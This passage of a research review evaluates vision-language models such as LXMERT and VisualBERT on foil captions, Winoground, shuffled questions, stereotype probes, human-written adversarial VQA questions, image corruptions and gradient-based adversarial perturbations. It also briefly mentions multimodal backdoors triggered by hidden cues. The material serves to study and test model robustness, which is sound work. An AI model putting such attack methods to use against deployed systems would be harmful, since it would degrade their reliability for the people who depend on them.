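| Action | 54.8% | 49.2% | 66.8% |
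| Who does what to whom | 45.8% | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| Answer about "she", "they" or "this" | 46.8% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
| Object noun (from the older *FOIL it!* dataset) | 87.1% | 48.5% | 80.7% |

There is no directly comparable human score. Three people judged each item, and Parcalabescu and colleagues kept the 87.7% for which at least two chose the true caption and rejected the foil. All three did so for 73.6% of the items.

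LXMERT averages 59.6% and GPT-2 averages 60.1% across all the tests, including a small second set of pronoun questions. LXMERT is best at detecting whether a named object is present. It is worse than GPT-2 at spatial relations and actions, where some foils, such as "A ball throws a tennis player," are implausible even without the picture. LXMERT apparently uses neither this implausibility nor the evidence in the picture.

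The counting tests show that LXMERT is biased toward small numbers. It scores 69.2% when all the numbers are small, but falls below chance when the true number is large and the foil is small. ViLBERT scores 73.7% on the same items, so not every model of this type shows the bias in this test. Frank and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Parcalabescu and others tested both models on counting and found more evidence that they predicted frequent numbers than that they used the image accurately.

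SVO-Probes (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tests models on subjects, verbs and objects. Parcalabescu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are insensitive to how a verb relates to its participants. This is consistent with LXMERT's score of 45.8% on who does what to whom.

VisualBERT's results are harder to interpret. In pre-training, it compared pairs of captions that usually differed in many ways, whereas a VALSE caption and its foil are nearly identical. Parcalabescu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused its low scores. On yes/no judgements, VisualBERT gave almost every sentence the same answer. Its scores therefore reflect the part of the model that judges matches more than what it learned from images.

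A version of ViLBERT trained jointly on 12 datasets scores 75.1% on average and 95.6% on judging whether something is present. This type of model can therefore do much better than LXMERT, although actions and spatial relations remain difficult.

### The same words in a different order

A model can detect many foils from single words. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, prevented this by using two captions with the same words in a different order. Four experts wrote 400 items, each with two captions and two matching pictures. One item contrasts "there is a mug in some grass" with "there is some grass in a mug". Suppose a model gives the four possible pairs these scores:

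| | Picture: mug in grass | Picture: grass in mug |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The text score is 1 if the model picks the right caption for each picture. Here it is 1, because 0.70 is higher than 0.60 and 0.90 is higher than 0.80. The image score is 1 if the model picks the right picture for each caption. Here it is 0, because the first caption scores 0.70 with the right picture and 0.80 with the wrong one. The group score is 1 only if the text and image scores are both 1, so it is also 0.

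The text score and the image score each depend on getting two independent comparisons right, so a model that assigned scores at random would get 25% on each. For the group score, both correct pairs must outscore both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 16.7%.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
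| UNITER, base | 32.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| ViLBERT | 23.8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| LXMERT | 19.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| VisualBERT | 15.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Like the models, people saw one picture and one caption at a time. At least ten people judged each pair, and its score was the share of them who said the picture and caption matched.

Image scores can fall far below chance when a model scores one picture higher than the other with both captions, because it then always gets one of the two comparisons wrong. Thrush and colleagues suggest this explanation for items whose pictures come from the same photo series, on which LXMERT and VisualBERT both have a group score of 0%. The same effect may help explain why image scores are lower than text scores, since the two captions share all their words while the pictures can differ a lot.

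A model can fail an item and still use the picture and the words together. In the mug example, the interaction is 0.70 + 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the score depends partly on how well the words fit the picture, but it depends more on which picture the model sees.

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, object that many items require more than an understanding of word order. They found other difficulties, or no real test of composition, in 229 of the 400 items. In 38, a decisive detail is small, blurred or hard to see for some other reason. Others have unusual pictures or awkward captions, and some captions fit both pictures when seen one at a time. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) notes that 19.5% of the items, by this classification, need complex reasoning. One requires reading the French words for "hot" and "cold". The models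 also do poorly on the remaining 171 items, which test composition directly.

LXMERT has a more basic problem, which is that it often can't link Winoground pictures to even roughly the right description. Diwan and colleagues gave each model one picture at a time and had it rank all 800 captions. The right caption was among LXMERT's top ten for 15.6% of the pictures, compared with 55.4% for UNITER and 78.4% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This task doesn't require telling a caption from the one that uses the same words in a different order, since both can be in the top ten. LXMERT's Winoground score is therefore weak evidence about how it handles word order in particular. The researchers suggest that LXMERT may do poorly because its pre-training used few distinct images, about 180,000 compared with 4.2 million for UNITER.

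Diwan and colleagues also tested whether poor handling of language caused the errors. They paraphrased each caption in several ways and checked whether a straight boundary could separate the vectors for the two captions' paraphrases. For LXMERT, it could in 81.3% of cases, compared with 10.9% when they assigned the paraphrases to the two groups at random. But adding the paraphrases to the matching test raised LXMERT's text score only from 17.25% (slightly different from Thrush and colleagues' result) to 17.50%. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is probably combining text with images. This is plausible, but some of the automatic paraphrases are clumsy or change the meaning, so they may not have helped any model much.

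### Shuffled questions

Word order also matters surprisingly little in ordinary VQA. Peng and colleagues tested models on VQA v2 questions with the words rearranged. For example, they changed "What color is the flower?" to "the flower what color is?", shuffled its words randomly, or reversed them.

| Order of words | LXMERT | BUTD | Question-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 65.6% | 45.1% |
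| Opening words moved to the end | 60.8% | 55.7% | 33.3% |
| Random | 56.3% | 49.8% | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 54.0% | 47.0% | 27.8% |

When the words were shuffled, LXMERT still correctly answered 82.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original order. This may not be a weakness, since a person could also guess what "flower the is color what" means and reasonably give the same answer.

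LXMERT trained only on questions whose words had been randomly shuffled scored 65.3% on normal questions, almost the same as the 65.7% it scored after normal training. Models evidently need to learn little about word order to do well on VQA v2, so a high score doesn't show that a model can distinguish a mug in grass from grass in a mug.

### Dividing a prediction between text and image

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted to measure how much the picture and the words each contribute without relying on accuracy, because accuracy tests can mislead even when a model works perfectly. Suppose a model correctly rejects "a cat" as the caption for a picture of a dog. If someone deletes the picture, the model still rejects the caption, so accuracy doesn't change and the picture appears not to matter.

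Their method, MM-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are the n words and image patches, and val(S) is the model's output when it sees only the subset S. The Shapley value of part j is its average effect when added to the other parts:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

The sum covers all subsets without j. The number of subsets grows exponentially, so in practice the method samples them at random. It then adds up the absolute values for each type of input and calculates the text share:

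text share = Σ|φ of words| / (Σ|φ of words| + Σ|φ of patches|)

Consider an input with one word and one patch, and two models whose outputs are:

| Visible input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Word only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Patch only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For model A, the word adds 0.1 on its own and 0.5 when the patch is already visible, so the word's Shapley value is 0.3. The patch adds 0.2 on its own and 0.6 when the word is already visible, an average of 0.4. The text share is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. For model B, the word always adds 0.3 and the patch always adds 0.4, so its text share is also 43%. Yet model A responds to the combination, while model B adds two separate effects. A balanced share therefore doesn't show that a model checks whether text and image fit together. It also doesn't show whether the model used the right words and patches or answered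 correctly.

LXMERT's text share varies considerably by task:

| Task | Text share |
|---|---|
| Answering VQA v2 questions | 51.5% |
| Answering GQA questions | 57.8% |
| Judging correct COCO captions | 35.5% |
| Judging random wrong captions | 62.8% |
| Judging true VALSE captions, average | 41.9% |

On the VALSE captions, CLIP's text share averages 50.7% and those of four ALBEF versions average between 56% and 62%, so the models don't all favour the same input. Text share is also largely unrelated to accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6% between the two counting tests with small numbers, while its text share only went from 47.3% to 46.4%.

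Earlier studies disagree about which input matters more. Frank and colleagues found that images mattered more than text, while Gat and colleagues found the opposite by replacing one input with a random one and measuring the loss of accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank side with Frank and colleagues on LXMERT, citing its 41.9% text share on VALSE. But the studies used different tasks, and when Parcalabescu and Frank compare LXMERT's Gat-style score with their own on VQA, MM-SHAP gives a balanced text share of 51.5%. The disagreement may therefore be partly about the tasks rather than the model.

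### Typical colours and genders

A stereotype test checks whether a model follows the image when the text suggests something else. For *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, Malik and Johansson (2022) chose 109 objects with a typical colour, such as tomatoes, and found one picture of each in that colour and one in another. The model had to fill the blank in a sentence such as "The color of this tomato is …". They also tested 19 objects without a typical colour, such as cars, and a completely black image. For comparison, they included FLAVA, a newer model that uses image patches.

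| Picture and what counts | VisualBERT | LXMERT | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colour, correct | 23% | 72% | 74% |
| Unusual colour, correct | 8% | 11% | 69% |
| Black image, typical colour given | 28% | 69% | 8% |
| No typical colour, correct | 0% | 47% | 89% |

LXMERT and FLAVA appear equally good on pictures of objects in their typical colours. When the colour changes, LXMERT gives the same answer in 76% of cases and FLAVA in 6%. LXMERT can sometimes recognise colours, since it gets 47% right for objects with no typical colour, but when shown a green tomato, it relies far too much on what it has learned about tomatoes.

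This is consistent with Frank and colleagues' finding that images strongly affect word prediction. They measured an average over ordinary captions and photographs, where the picture usually helps to identify what a phrase refers to. An unusual colour is a rare case in which the text makes a wrong answer seem very likely.

The gender test uses 50 sentences, each with a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. Nineteen sentences describe activities stereotyped as male, 21 describe activities stereotyped as female, and 10 describe activities with no gender stereotype. The table shows how often the model's most probable gendered word was male.

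| Sentence | Picture | VisualBERT | LXMERT | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male stereotype | Man | 89% | 84% | 84% |
| Male stereotype | Woman | 89% | 68% | 32% |
| Female stereotype | Man | 71% | 95% | 81% |
| Female stereotype | Woman | 81% | 76% | 19% |
| No stereotype | Man | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| No stereotype | Woman | 70% | 40% | 10% |

VisualBERT's choices hardly reflect the person in the picture, while LXMERT's do to some extent, particularly when the activity isn't stereotyped. Both models favoured male words even in sentences about activities stereotyped as female, although Malik and Johansson had expected them to follow the stereotypes. This looks more like a general preference for male words, perhaps because words such as "he" are common in the training text. The groups are small, so one sentence can change a result by 5 to 10 points.

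### Learning from text and answering from pictures

If a model represented a red circle in a picture and the words "red circle" the same way, it might learn a task from text and then do it with pictures. Chow, Tan and Kan tested this in *TRAVLR* with artificial scenes of coloured shapes on a grid. Each scene has a picture and a full description, with sentences such as "There is a red circle at A 1", so either is enough to judge a statement like "The red circle is right of the blue triangle". The four tasks involve positions, numbers, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and comparisons of quantity.

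*TraVLR* (2021) covers tests of VisualBERT, LXMERT, UNITER and ALBEF after training on pictures, descriptions or both. The models did well when the test used the same type of input as the training, but none could transfer what it had learned to the other type. They also had limited success when one type was added or removed. A later version of the paper reports that a few examples of the new type weren't enough to enable transfer, and that all the models had a strong bias towards text.

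This is evidence that the models lack a fully shared representation of pictures and words, but not that they fail to use the two together. To answer a question about a picture, a model must link the words to the picture, but it doesn't need to be able to replace one with the other. The scenes also differ greatly from the photographs and natural captions used in pre-training, which makes transfer harder.

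### Applying the tests to current models

FLAVA, a newer model, avoids much of LXMERT's colour bias, but the results don't show why. FLAVA uses a different image encoder from LXMERT and was trained on about 70 million image-text pairs.

Some of these tests need to be adapted for current vision-language models. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* notes that text-generating models are not straightforward to evaluate on Winoground, which requires a score for every picture-caption pair. A tester could instead ask the model whether each caption fits each picture and require all four answers to be right. Random guessing would then solve 1/16 of the items, or about 6%, so the results wouldn't be comparable with the group scores above. VALSE has been easier to reuse, and *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning* (2024) applies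 it to large multimodal language models.

The recent work most similar to the colour test is the counting study by Alzahrani and colleagues. When models were shown a parrot with an altered number of legs, for example, they often gave the usual number. MM-SHAP could attribute much of such a prediction to the image, because the model would need the picture to recognise the parrot. The error can be detected only by changing the number of legs and checking whether the answer changes.

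## Questions written by people to defeat a model

To collect human-adversarial questions, researchers let people question a working model about a picture and keep the valid questions it gets wrong. Each is a new question, unlike a computed perturbation, which makes a small change to an existing input. The method also doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular weakness beforehand, as foils, altered pictures and reversed priors do.

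*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei et al., 2021) compared questions altered by programs with questions written by crowd workers. One program, which replaces words with synonyms, fooled a VQA model in 1.4% of cases. Another, which translates questions into a different language and back, did so in 11.6%. A third reached 88.6%, but it attacks only questions of more than ten words, about 5% of the total. Some of the changes also altered the right answer, because near-synonyms such as "window" and "skylight" may not describe the same thing in a picture. The crowd workers succeeded 38.1% of the time.

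### Collecting AdVQA

Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA by having crowd workers ask MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, questions about COCO photographs. The model answered each question immediately, and the worker continued until it got one wrong or had answered at least ten correctly. Two other workers then judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it can be answered without the picture. A third worker settled disagreements, and ten people then answered each remaining question.

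The workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 43.71% of them. The checks confirmed 28,522, or 37.69% of all the questions. The equivalent rate was 9.52% for *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a text-only dataset built in a similar way. One of the confirmed questions asks for the brand of a television. The correct answer is LG, but VisualBERT predicts Sony and ViLBERT predicts Samsung.

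Sheng and colleagues then tested other models on the confirmed questions:

| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |
| VisualBERT | 70.37% | 28.70% |
| ViLBERT | 69.42% | 27.36% |
| ViLT | 64.52% | 27.11% |
| UNITER, base | 71.87% | 25.16% |
| UNITER, large | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| BERT, question only | 39.47% | 26.90% |
| Most common answer per question type | – | 27.39% |

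People agree more on the answers to AdVQA questions than on the answers to VQA v2 questions, so vague questions can't explain the low scores. VisualBERT, the best of these models, scores less than two points higher than a rule that answers "no" to every yes/no question, "2" to every number question and "unanswerable" to everything else.

### Counting, reading and yes/no questions

The workers mostly turned to questions that are hard for these models. Number questions make up 42% of AdVQA's test set, compared with 12% of VQA v2's, while the share of yes/no questions falls from 38% to 18%. This change alone would lower the average, but accuracy is also low within each type:

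| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 62.3% | 31.1% | 9.3% |
| BERT, question only | 67.6% | 26.9% | 9.3% |
| VisualBERT | 55.5% | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| ViLBERT | 55.6% | 29.5% | 16.7% |
| M4C | 56.7% | 38.0% | 22.7% |

VisualBERT's overall score is close to BERT's, but it scores almost twice as high on the open questions in the last column, so the picture is of some use to it. It loses this advantage on yes/no questions because of how the dataset was built. If MoViE+MCAN wrongly answered "yes", the right answer is "no", so any model that tends to give the same answers as MoViE+MCAN does badly. A model that never sees the picture, such as BERT, is less likely to give those answers.

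Some failures occur because the model cannot read text in the picture. For 15.4% of AdVQA's validation questions, a text-recognition program finds the answer in that text. M4C, which takes recognised text as an extra input, scores 33.52% on AdVQA, the highest of the models that Sheng and colleagues trained, although VisualBERT beats it on VQA v2. A classifier with a standard VQA v2 answer list cannot correctly answer another 22.8% of the validation questions.

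### Three rounds against LXMERT and UNITER

AdVQA's results don't include LXMERT, but LXMERT was one of the models that workers tried to fool in Adversarial VQA, by Li, Lei and colleagues. Each question went to a model chosen at random from LXMERT and the two sizes of UNITER. Workers had up to five tries per picture and judged the model's answers themselves. Nine other people then answered each question that appeared to fool the model. The pictures came from the web in the first two rounds, and the third round added film frames and Reddit posts. None came from COCO, which avoids the overlap with LXMERT's pre-training data that affects many other benchmarks.

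The researchers retrained the models on the new questions after each round, but the models didn't become harder to fool. The validated error rate rose from 35.2% in the first round to 49.0% in the second, probably in part because the workers had learned what to ask. It fell to 34.4% in the third, but that round used different pictures, so the figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

The table shows accuracy on the test questions from all three rounds, before and after adding the Adversarial VQA training questions to the ordinary training data. The question writers did not target BUTD or ClipBERT. ClipBERT uses a grid of image features instead of regions from an object detector.

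| Model | VQA v2 | Adversarial VQA, before | Adversarial VQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 72.3% | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| UNITER, base | 72.7% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| UNITER, large | 73.8% | 20.6% | 24.8% |
| BUTD | 67.6% | 19.7% | 22.8% |
| ClipBERT | 69.1% | 21.2% | 24.4% |

People score about 78% when one person's answer is compared with the other nine. UNITER's base version scores about the same without the picture as with the picture, between 17% and 21% without it, depending on the round.

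Li, Lei and colleagues sorted 300 questions from each round by type. Counting questions rose from 23% to 35% over the three rounds, and questions about relations between objects from 8% to 28%. Questions that required reading text averaged 15%. These shares cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often each type of question fools a model.

Training on the new questions also helped a little on other tests. The base version of UNITER improved from 64.6% to 65.4% on VQA-Rephrasings and from 50.0% to 51.4% on VQA-LOL's Supplement set. On pictures with one counted object erased, its share of inconsistent answers fell from 40.0% to 38.4%. Li, Lei and colleagues call the dataset effective for this purpose. That description is generous for gains of about a point, given how much scores can vary between training runs.

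### What a low score proves

MoViE+MCAN scores 10.33% on AdVQA, but this score is almost no measure of its ability because the dataset consists of questions it got wrong. On questions where all ten people gave the same answer, it scores about 0.1%, so nearly all of the 10.33% comes from questions where people disagreed.

A copy of MoViE+MCAN that Sheng and colleagues trained with a different random seed scores 26.64%, so some of the difficulty is specific to the weights of the model that the workers attacked. The researchers suggest that the workers had adapted to that model. They also note that they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best checkpoint of every other model, which wasn't possible for the attacked one. Checkpoint choice can't explain much of the 16-point difference between the attacked model and its copy, because even training VisualBERT on all the validation questions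 raised its score by only 4.4 points.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object in general to building benchmarks from questions that a particular model gets wrong. A new model can score well by making different errors from that model, even if it makes more of them, because the test omits questions that only the new model gets wrong. Suppose people write 100 questions and model A gets 70 right, so the test consists of the 30 it missed. Model B gets 80 of the 100 right, and all 20 of its errors are among A's 30, so it scores 10/30, or 33%. Model C gets 50 right, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it scores about 50% and ranks above B. The test also leaves out any skill that A has mastered, even if other models lack it.

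There is evidence for this effect in text-only models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter easy examples out of existing test sets. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all models' scores, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and scores fell most for models built on the same pre-trained weights as the filter. Two sets of questions written by people to defeat a model showed signs of the same disadvantage for that model, though two are too few for a firm conclusion.

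Sheng and colleagues reply that all the models do poorly on AdVQA, so the questions mostly expose weaknesses that the models share. Their results can be used for a rough check. Leaving out the claims that failed validation, MoViE+MCAN answered about 60% of the workers' questions correctly. The retrained copy should also get about 60% on AdVQA if its errors were unrelated to the original's, and about 10% if they were identical. It scored 26.64%, a third of the way from identical to unrelated, so most of the difficulty remains after retraining.

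The questions are also hard for other architectures. VisualBERT, ViLBERT, ViLT and UNITER all score within about two points of the retrained copy of MoViE+MCAN. If the questions exploited something peculiar to MoViE+MCAN's design, the copy should score clearly lower than the others. Similarly, BUTD and ClipBERT score between 19.7% and 21.2% on Adversarial VQA without any training on its questions. All these models were trained on VQA v2, which may cause many of their shared errors.

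The reply therefore rebuts the claim that AdVQA only measures one model's quirks, but it doesn't show that AdVQA ranks models reliably. VisualBERT beats UNITER's base version by 3.5 points on AdVQA but loses to it by 1.5 on VQA v2, and the reason may just be that VisualBERT's errors overlap less with MoViE+MCAN's. VisualBERT's score of 28.70% also doesn't mean that people could fool it with seven questions out of ten. Finding that out would require repeating the collection with VisualBERT as the target. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions of this kind, to compare how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each of several systems.

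### VILLA and later models

Training against computed perturbations doesn't seem to help much with questions people write to defeat a model. VILLA is a version of UNITER trained with perturbations to its word and region vectors. On AdVQA, VILLA base scores 25.14%, within 0.02 points of UNITER base, and VILLA large scores 25.79%, about a point below UNITER large. On Adversarial VQA, VILLA base scores 0.9 points higher than UNITER base, and the two large models are level. The base model's lead grows to 2 points when both base models are also trained on Adversarial VQA questions.

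Li, Lei and colleagues explain that such perturbations hardly change which types of questions and objects appear in the training data. This is plausible, since slightly altering the vector for "dog" adds no examples of counting dogs or reading signs.

PaliGemma-3B, the small generative model from 2024, does considerably better on AdVQA than VisualBERT, which scores 28.70%. Huang and colleagues report that PaliGemma scores 30.46% before fine-tuning and 49.82% after fine-tuning on VQA v2. The best of their more cautious fine-tuning methods reaches 50.99%. The comparison with VisualBERT is approximate because they used 10,000 AdVQA questions, fewer than the full test set. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, PaliGemma still scores 36 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2, where it reaches 86.29%, even though the AdVQA questions weren't written with it in mind.

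*NaturalBench* (2024) tested 55 newer models, including GPT-4o, on 10,000 questions that people had checked. A partly automatic process collected the questions, so they don't count as questions written by people to defeat a model. As in VQA v2, each question comes with two pictures that require different answers. People scored above 90%, and leading models were 50% to 70% behind, often giving the same answer for both pictures.

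These results don't cover the models of 2026. AdVQA's questions target the errors of a system from 2020, and a current model's errors may be quite different, so a higher score wouldn't show that a current model is hard to fool. Sheng and colleagues proposed having people write new questions to fool each new leading model, which would directly measure how easy it is to fool.

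## Image corruption and adversarial perturbation

AdVQA's crowd workers wrote new questions about unaltered photographs. Other tests keep the question and change the image's pixels, either with corruptions such as blur, noise or snow, or with adversarial perturbations computed to make a particular model fail.

Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, treat the difference as one between an average and a worst case. Robustness to corruption is a model's average accuracy over the kinds of damage likely to occur. For an adversarial perturbation, the program looks for the change δ that raises the model's loss the most within a size limit ε:

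maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y the right answer, f the model and L its loss.

A model can tolerate random noise and still fail on a computed change of the same size. A linear example, much simpler than a real model, shows how. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and each value may move by 0.008. If every value moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.8. If the directions are random, most of the moves cancel, and the typical change is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 0.008, a hundred times smaller.

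Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. For text, the limit is the number of words that can be replaced. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, allowed pixel changes of 2/255 and one replaced word. Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, allowed three replaced words and, for most models, pixel changes of up to 8/255.

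Studies also differ in what the attacker knows. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box attacks, which have full access to the target model, from black-box attacks, which don't. A common black-box test, called transfer, computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. In the test by Guan and colleagues, VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 16.6%, a success rate of (70.8 − 16.6) / 70.8, or about 76.5%.

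A multimodal backdoor is a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with training so that a trigger hidden in an image or text later produces an answer the attacker chose.

### What the object detector changes

LXMERT and VisualBERT receive region features from an object detector instead of pixels, so corrupting or perturbing the image can cause errors in two ways. The detector may miss an object, or it may find the object but produce different features for it. The final score doesn't show which happened.

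The detector also makes perturbations harder to compute. Finding the most harmful change requires the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to each pixel. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) explains that the gradient can't pass from the answer back to the pixels because the detector discards overlapping boxes through non-max suppression, a step that has no gradient. Slight changes to the picture can also alter the proposed boxes disproportionately. These obstacles don't make the model robust, because harmful pictures may exist that a gradient-based search can't find.

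Researchers can avoid the problem by perturbing the region features directly, but this tests only the transformer, not the whole system. An attacker who can only supply an image can't set its features at will. A pixel limit such as 8/255 also has no obvious meaning for features, which aren't on a scale from 0 to 255.

ViLT, ALBEF and CLIP have no detector, so the gradient reaches their input pixels. Most published results are for models of this type. Besides Guan and colleagues' study, the only one in the table that includes LXMERT and VisualBERT is *Generative Visual Question Answering* (Shen, Singh and Kumar, 2023).

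| Study | What changes | Models with region features | Models without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and colleagues | Corrupted pictures | None | ViLT, BLIP, VLE, PNP, LLaVA-1.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Newly generated pictures | LXMERT, VisualBERT | ViLT, ALBEF, VLMo, OFA, BLIP-2 |
| Guan and colleagues | Perturbed pictures and words | LXMERT, VisualBERT | ViLT, VLE |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perturbed pictures and words | None | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP |
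| Lu and colleagues | The same, transferred between models | None | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP, BLIP |

### Blur, noise and other corruption

Ishmam and colleagues applied 14 corruptions, each at five severities, to 3,000 VQA v2 photographs with about 16,000 questions. The corruptions are four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, splatter, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The relative drop is the lost accuracy divided by the accuracy on clean photographs.

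| Model | Clean pictures | Average under corruption | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 65.7% | 7.76% |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 71.0% | 9.29% |
| VLE | 77.1% | 69.3% | 10.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 79.8% | 72.5% | 9.21% |
| PNP | 64.8% | 44.6% | 31.19% |

PNP, which passes captions of the picture to a text-only question-answering model, is by far the most fragile model. On average across the models, shot noise lowers accuracy by 23.6% of its original value, zoom blur by 22.1%, and brightness changes by only 6.6%. The ranking of corruptions partly reflects how strong the researchers made each one.

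Ishmam and colleagues combine five measures into a single score, the Visual Robustness Error: the relative rise in error at the mildest severity, the range of the error, its slope across severities, its average, and its average difference from the error on clean images. They rescale each measure from 0 to 1 across the tested models and corruptions and, by default, weight all five equally.

On this score ViLT is the most robust model, and the researchers conclude that better performance doesn't necessarily imply more robustness. But LLaVA-1.5's 13B version is more accurate than ViLT under all 14 corruptions. Two of the five measures divide by the model's own lowest or clean error, which penalises accurate models. A five-point loss of accuracy raises ViLT's error by about 17%, from 28.7% to 33.7%, but the LLaVA model's by about 25%, from 20.2% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the corrupted images is more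 useful than this score for choosing a model.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied 17 changes to images and 16 to text. It tested 12 models on retrieval, visual reasoning, visual entailment, captioning and generating images from text, but not on question answering. It also introduced two metrics, the MultiModal Impact score and the Missing Object Rate. The most harmful changes were zoom blur for images and changes to single characters for text.

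Qiu and colleagues found the models more sensitive to changes in images than in text, roughly the opposite of what Jimenez and colleagues concluded from CARETS. The results are compatible, partly because CARETS hid only the irrelevant background, whereas zoom blur also affects the relevant object.

### New pictures of the same scenes

Shen and colleagues tested LXMERT and VisualBERT on newly generated images rather than corrupted ones. They took 600 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, split equally among yes/no, number and "other" questions. For each question, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a new image from the original image's captions and the word "Futuristic". They corrected the expected answers that no longer matched the new images.

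| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Answers that became right or wrong | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 62.7% | 46.3% | 21.0% | 48.5 |
| VisualBERT | 33.0% | 32.0% | 2.3% | 45.7 |
| ViLT | 76.3% | 53.0% | 19.9% | 59.6 |

The combined score is 1.5 times the accuracy on the generated pictures minus the share of answers that changed between right and wrong. The researchers chose the weight of 1.5 themselves.

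VisualBERT scores 33.0% on the original photographs, less than half its usual VQA v2 score. Shen and colleagues checked their code and attributed the low score to randomness in a small sample, but the sampling error for 600 questions is about 2 points, too small to explain the gap. The larger share of number questions makes the sample harder, but LXMERT still reaches 62.7% on it. A fault in how VisualBERT received its inputs seems more likely. This could also explain why VisualBERT looks remarkably stable, since a model that makes little use of the picture will change few answers when the picture changes.

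The researchers suggest that LXMERT outperforms VisualBERT because it encodes text and image separately. They call the models otherwise nearly identical, but the models also differ in pre-training, and VisualBERT's result is too odd to support any comparison. LXMERT's 16-point loss is more believable, but it measures performance on unusual new scenes and provides little evidence about blur or noise. The CARETS test with hidden backgrounds remains the best evidence on how blur affects LXMERT.

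### Perturbations against LXMERT and VisualBERT

Guan and colleagues attacked four models with full access to their weights, using 5,000 VQA v2 validation questions. Their method uses attention and its gradients to choose which parts of the picture and words to change. The table gives success rates at the largest limits they tried.

| Model | Picture only | Three words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
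| VisualBERT | 53.4% | 37.7% | 76.5% |
| LXMERT | 55.5% | 59.5% | 84.1% |
| ViLT | 58.0% | 51.0% | 85.5% |
| VLE | 68.1% | 66.5% | 88.3% |

VLE's higher attack success rates don't show that it is less robust, because the attack could change its images by up to 14/255 instead of 8/255. Yes/no questions were the hardest to attack. VisualBERT answered 40.1% of them correctly under attack, but no more than 3.5% of any other type.

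Changing three words is a lot for a question as short as "What colour is the bus?" If the new words alter the meaning, the old answer may no longer be right, in which case a changed answer isn't a failure. Five students rated how well the altered questions kept their meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.42 for the questions used against LXMERT and 0.44 for those used against VisualBERT. Guan and colleagues describe the altered questions as largely indistinguishable from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings. The picture-only column is therefore safer to rely on.

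Even that column needs careful interpretation for LXMERT and VisualBERT. Guan and colleagues state the size limit in pixels but say they used regional features, and they don't explain how they carry the gradient back through the detector to the pixels. Their figures for LXMERT are also inconsistent. The success rate with both inputs changed is 84.1% in one table and 80.2% in another, and in the breakdown by question type, the model's overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy on any single type.

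The rates are also lower bounds on the models' vulnerability, since a better attack may exist. A simpler combination of two existing methods succeeded against LXMERT in 94.3% of cases. On a spatial-reasoning dataset, the researchers raised their own attack's success rate against VisualBERT from 53.0% to between 86% and 90% by adding a term to its objective. This undermines their suggestion that VisualBERT is more robust on that task than LXMERT and ViLT.

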